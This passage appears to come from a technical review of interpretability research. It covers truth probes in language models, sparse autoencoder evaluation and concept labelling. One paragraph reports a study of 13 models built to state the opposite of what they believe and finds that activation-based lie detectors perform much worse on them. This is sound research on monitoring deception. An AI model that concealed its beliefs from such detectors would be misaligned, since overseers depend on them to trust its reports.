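Another response to these failures is to fit probes on more varied data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used more than 40 datasets and found that the variety of datasets improved performance on new tasks much more than the number of examples did. The paper presents this as support for a single boundary between true and false that holds across tasks.

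Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They fitted probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe fitted on one kind worked well on the others.

The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two other sets. In one, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so false statements were expected. The other contained answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. Its labels record whether the model kept its original answer. A changed answer can be correct, so there is little reason to expect a probe of factual truth to do well on this set.

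When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the sets together, it did well on each set. They conclude that a general direction exists even though probes fitted on single sets fail to find it. They also removed the general directions from the activations and found other directions that each worked for one kind of truth and were near chance on the other kinds.

However, a direction that separates true from false statements of every kind may not correspond to one general concept. Suppose true and false facts have activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while true and false ethical judgements have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model then has two unrelated codes, but the dot product with (1, 1) is still 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. One could test it by fitting the joint probe on all but one kind of statement and trying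 it on the kind left out. If the probe only sums separate codes, there is no reason to expect it to work on a new kind.

They also added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed factual questions. On average, the specialised directions slightly raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. This would make sense if the general direction were a sum of specialised ones, some of them unrelated to factual questions.

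### What a truth probe may be said to measure

A truth probe measures some property that matched the labels on its fitting data, and each test that separates the candidate properties rules some of them out. For Llama-2 and short factual statements, these tests have ruled out wording, likelihood and simple association when the fitting data include negations. This supports the claim that the activations contain information about whether such statements are true. Most published probes have not been shown to measure truth in conversations, where the prompt may ask for something other than the truth.

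Experiments differ on whether a model uses the information. Marks and Tegmark made Llama-2 treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing activations along the directions they found. In one of Jayabahu's tests, the probe that read the bit more accurately had less effect on the model's answers when its direction was added to the activations.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so a lie detector has to be tested on models whose beliefs are known. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models and used their written reasoning to verify that each believed the opposite of what it said. All the detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

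A final limit is that someone has to decide what counts as true, including how to label statements that are neither true nor false. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a probe's boundary moves when that decision changes. A test can distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks popular opinion by using common misconceptions, which experts can label. But nobody can yet label the statements on which truth and expert opinion differ, so no test of this kind can distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks expert opinion.

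## Sparse autoencoder features matched to named concepts

To find a truth direction, researchers start with a concept and look for it in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into thousands of parts without using labels, and people or language models then name the parts, for example "dog" or "Arabic text".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation is often hard to name because it responds to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a network represents more concepts than a layer has activations. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, the directions overlap, and the activations for any one input are a weighted sum of a few of them.

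A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers,

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

where the function f sets most of the numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and a feature is active when its entry isn't zero. The decoder has a direction dⱼ for every feature and uses the active ones to rebuild the activations:

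x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b_dec.

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, grows with the total activity of the features.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. The second has the lower loss and uses only one feature. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. TopK keeps the k largest feature activations for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs.

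Nothing in the loss refers to concepts. Researchers hope that the most economical parts will also be meaningful ones.

### A feature for grass called "dog"

One way to name a feature is to record which annotated images or texts activate it and choose the label that matches those activations with the highest F1. In the other method, which needs no labelled dataset, a language model reads texts that strongly activate the feature and describes what they have in common. A second model then uses only the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the description's score is the share of correct predictions.

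Both scores depend on what occurs together in the data. Suppose a feature responds to grass, and 1,000 photographs contain the following:

| Photographs | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 90 | 90 |
| Dog, no grass | 10 | 0 |
| Grass, no dog | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 890 | 0 |

If the annotators marked dogs but not grass, researchers see only this confusion table:

| | Dog | No dog |
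|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 890 |

Suppose a feature activates on grass, and a set of photographs includes 100 with grass and 100 with dogs, of which 90 show both. As a detector of dogs, the feature has 90% precision and 90% recall, so its F1 is 0.90 and it gets the name "dog". If the description "contains a dog" is tested on equal numbers of activating and non-activating photographs, it is right for 90% of the first group and 99% of the second, a score of 0.94. Only the 20 photographs that show a dog or grass without the other reveal the mistake.

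### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each example. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and an average number of active features that matched the data.

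In the more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%.

The recovered directions were almost all very common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every rare concept.

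Frequency is only part of the explanation. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in its decoder. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to find them.

### Partly random autoencoders

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed while the encoder learned. In the second, the directions could move slightly but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

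Several tests check how well sparse autoencoder features match named concepts. *Sparse probing* picks the one or five features that best separate texts with a concept, such as a profession, from texts without it, and trains a classifier on only those features. *Causal editing* replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French. The score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the other facts.

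These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features for 2,304 activations:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
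| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability by scoring feature descriptions written by a language model. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and a baseline scored 0.87. They conclude that such tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they describe this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The 0.69 on probing comes from the random decoder, and the 0.73 on editing comes from the nearly random one. The random decoder's 0.55 on editing is a poor result, because an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 for preserving the other facts. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, but still scored 0.49 on editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.53, so the editing test there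 barely distinguished the two.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest, because two of the three have a trained encoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and probing and descriptions depend only on that. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

The nearly random decoder has considerable freedom too. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

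d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, so d can have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of these decoder directions. That rules out an exact match but not a useful partial one. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

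Even so, the random decoder scores high on probing. The trained SAE closes 9% of the gap between that score and the maximum of 1 when the probe uses one feature, and 26% when it uses five. Selection helps explain the random decoder's high score, since a few of 73,728 features will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The trained SAE's advantage with one feature may not be real. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the same kind of test on one unchanged SAE and found that a difference between two single runs must exceed about 0.035 to be reliable. The advantage here is 0.029, though it averages three runs.

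Across all the models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-feature probing and editing. There were only three runs of each SAE, so the other 19 comparisons don't establish that the baselines are equally good.

On artificial activations, Chanin found that SAEs with higher probing scores usually recovered the true directions better. But an SAE could score almost perfectly with mediocre features. In the simplest of these tasks, with 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs.

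Korznikov and colleagues' baselines all use activations from a trained language model, so their scores are not evidence against the model representing the concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, instead randomised the language model and trained SAEs on its activations. In many settings, the descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well as those for trained models. As in the experiments with random encoders and part-of-speech tags, a random network's activations still depend on the input words. A feature active only on the word "protest" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything.

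### Changing one attribute of a photograph

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features to human labels, then tested the matches on altered images. They trained the SAEs on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes.

A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features. For "striped belly", one feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore matched each label to a small group of features. Their procedure picks the feature that best fits the label, sets aside the labelled images that this feature covers, and looks for another that fits the rest. It stops after three features, or earlier if F1 stops improving. The group counts as active when any of its features is active. In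 nearly all their tests, groups matched the labels better than single features did.

The matches were tested by using an image-editing program to change one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. The edits were checked with a classifier and by hand. If a feature called "dog" actually responds to grass, it should stay active when an edit removes the dog but leaves the grass.

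The *TAPAScore* counts how often the matched groups change in the right direction. Suppose 100 birds are changed from solid to spotted. The group for "spotted" becomes active in 60 cases and inactive in 5, a net change of 0.55. The group for "solid" becomes active in 10 and inactive in 40, a net change of −0.30. The score is the change for the added attribute minus the change for the removed one, or 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85.

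Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activity. The table shows which measures could distinguish them on CLIP.

| Measure | What it measures | Trained compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | F1 between features and human labels | Clearly higher |
| TAPAScore | Response to a changed attribute | Clearly higher; untrained near zero |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little difference |
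| FMS | How specifically features predict labelled attributes | Higher for scenes, little difference for birds |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | Lower |

An untrained SAE may do well on CKNNA simply because a random transformation of long lists of numbers often roughly preserves which lists are close together. This can happen even if the SAE contains no nameable features.

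An untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than the partly trained SAEs used by Korznikov and colleagues. Applying TAPAScore to an SAE with a nearly random decoder would be a harder test of whether the measure detects the learning that matters.

Testing with altered images also reveals misleading matches that the labels alone do not. For birds, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as the number of features grew, up to 2,048, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger set contains more features that match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting an untrained SAE's score from the matching scores, and the two measures still diverged. For everyday scenes, the matching scores of groups had almost no correlation with TAPAScore across SAEs, so a better match did not help predict which SAE would respond correctly.

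### Steering one concept and changing others

Changing the image tests whether a feature responds to a concept. *Steering* tests the opposite direction by changing the feature and observing the effect on the model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered features on sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area they knew exactly. They generated the sentences with an artificial grammar, so they could also control how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

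The features looked specific on ordinary measures. Most carried information about only one concept, which suggests that steering a feature should affect only that concept. Each concept was spread over many features, however, and a probe kept improving until it could use at least ten of them.

Mueller and colleagues then picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on each value of a concept, such as "positive", and set it to five times its highest normal activity. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log odds of every value. The *selectivity* of steering (a different quantity from a probe's selectivity) is

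size of the intended change / sum of the sizes of the changes in other concepts.

A drop in "negative" when "positive" rises doesn't count against a feature, because both are values of sentiment. With nearly uncorrelated training data, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for three kinds of SAE on two language models. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. If they were spread evenly over eight other values, each would be half as large as the intended change. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.21.

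Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This does not show that the features are independent. Suppose one feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "positive" by 3. Together they raise "positive" by 4, as addition predicts, even though the first feature changes sentiment as well as subject area.

Strong steering may account for some of the interference. Activations steered at five times a feature's normal maximum can lie far from the probes' training data, where the probes are less reliable. The probes performed at chance on one another's concepts, but that test used ordinary sentences rather than steered activations. The study also covers only four concepts in artificial text, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. It does show that a feature can look specific to one concept in a table of correlations even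 though steering it also affects other concepts.

### The same neuron, "horse" or "pool table"

The choice of labelled dataset can change the name a feature is given, even when the model and the method stay the same. Suppose researchers test the invented grass feature on another 1,000 photographs, of which 10 show a dog on grass, 90 show a dog indoors, and 90 show a lawn with no dog. Precision and recall for "dog" are both 10%, and F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.10.

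In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that the name given to a neuron can depend on the dataset used to name it. They named 123 neurons in a scene-classification network using two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the neurons received very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron may respond to both concepts, but its match with the other dataset's name was usually too weak to meet the method's own threshold.

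They also fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts separately on Pascal and ADE20k. Each direction detected its concept well in the collection it was fitted on, yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. This may be because the concepts appear in different surroundings in each collection. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and an explanation of "corn field" based on Pascal included dogs. But very different directions can also separate the same images when there are many activations and few examples. Fitting directions on two halves of one collection would show how much of the disagreement comes from small samples.

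In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can recognise a concept from its surroundings alone. They trained a probe to recognise horses and collected 50 images without horses that it labelled "horse". They then trained a second probe to separate these 50 from other images without horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained like the second one recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance.

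The two probes are similar partly because the first was used to select the second's examples. If the first probe had learned something about the shape of a horse, its mistakes might include cows, and the second probe could learn that shape from them. Images generated to activate the probes as strongly as possible give more direct evidence about whether the probes respond to an object's surroundings. Those for "horse" contained grass or hay, and those for "car" contained roads and vegetation. The images contained less of this background when the probes were trained on masks of the object instead of whole-image labels, so the result depends on what annotators mark in each image as well as which images they mark.

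### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Many of the disappointing results concern concepts that researchers chose in advance. In Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), for example, classifiers built on SAE features did no better across 113 tasks than classifiers built directly on the activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that SAEs are poorly suited to detecting concepts that are already known. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, and someone who already has labels for "dog" can train a probe. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it offers a list of candidates.

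In one example, researchers want to know which concepts predict whether people click on a news headline. They look for SAE features that predict clicks, have a language model describe them, and get candidate concepts such as "protests or actions of dissent". They can then test a candidate without the SAE by labelling new headlines for protest and checking whether the labels predict clicks. If the description matched the feature poorly, the test may fail, but the wrong name doesn't produce a false finding.

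A random set of features might also supply candidates, so this defence still needs evidence that training the SAE helps. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) provides some evidence from a different task, finding corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics. Trained features significantly outperformed the same number of equally sparse random features in 16 of 17 comparisons.

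Discoveries about a model itself are harder to check in this way. Peng and colleagues also cite work that uses such features to find out what a language model represents while it completes a poem or adds numbers. If a feature called "rabbit" is active as the model begins a line, the conclusion that the model is representing a rabbit depends on the name being right. Labelling new poems for rabbits can't show whether it is. That would take a test that separates rabbits from whatever usually accompanies them, and an intervention on the feature that stops the model writing about rabbits but leaves the rest of the poem much the same.
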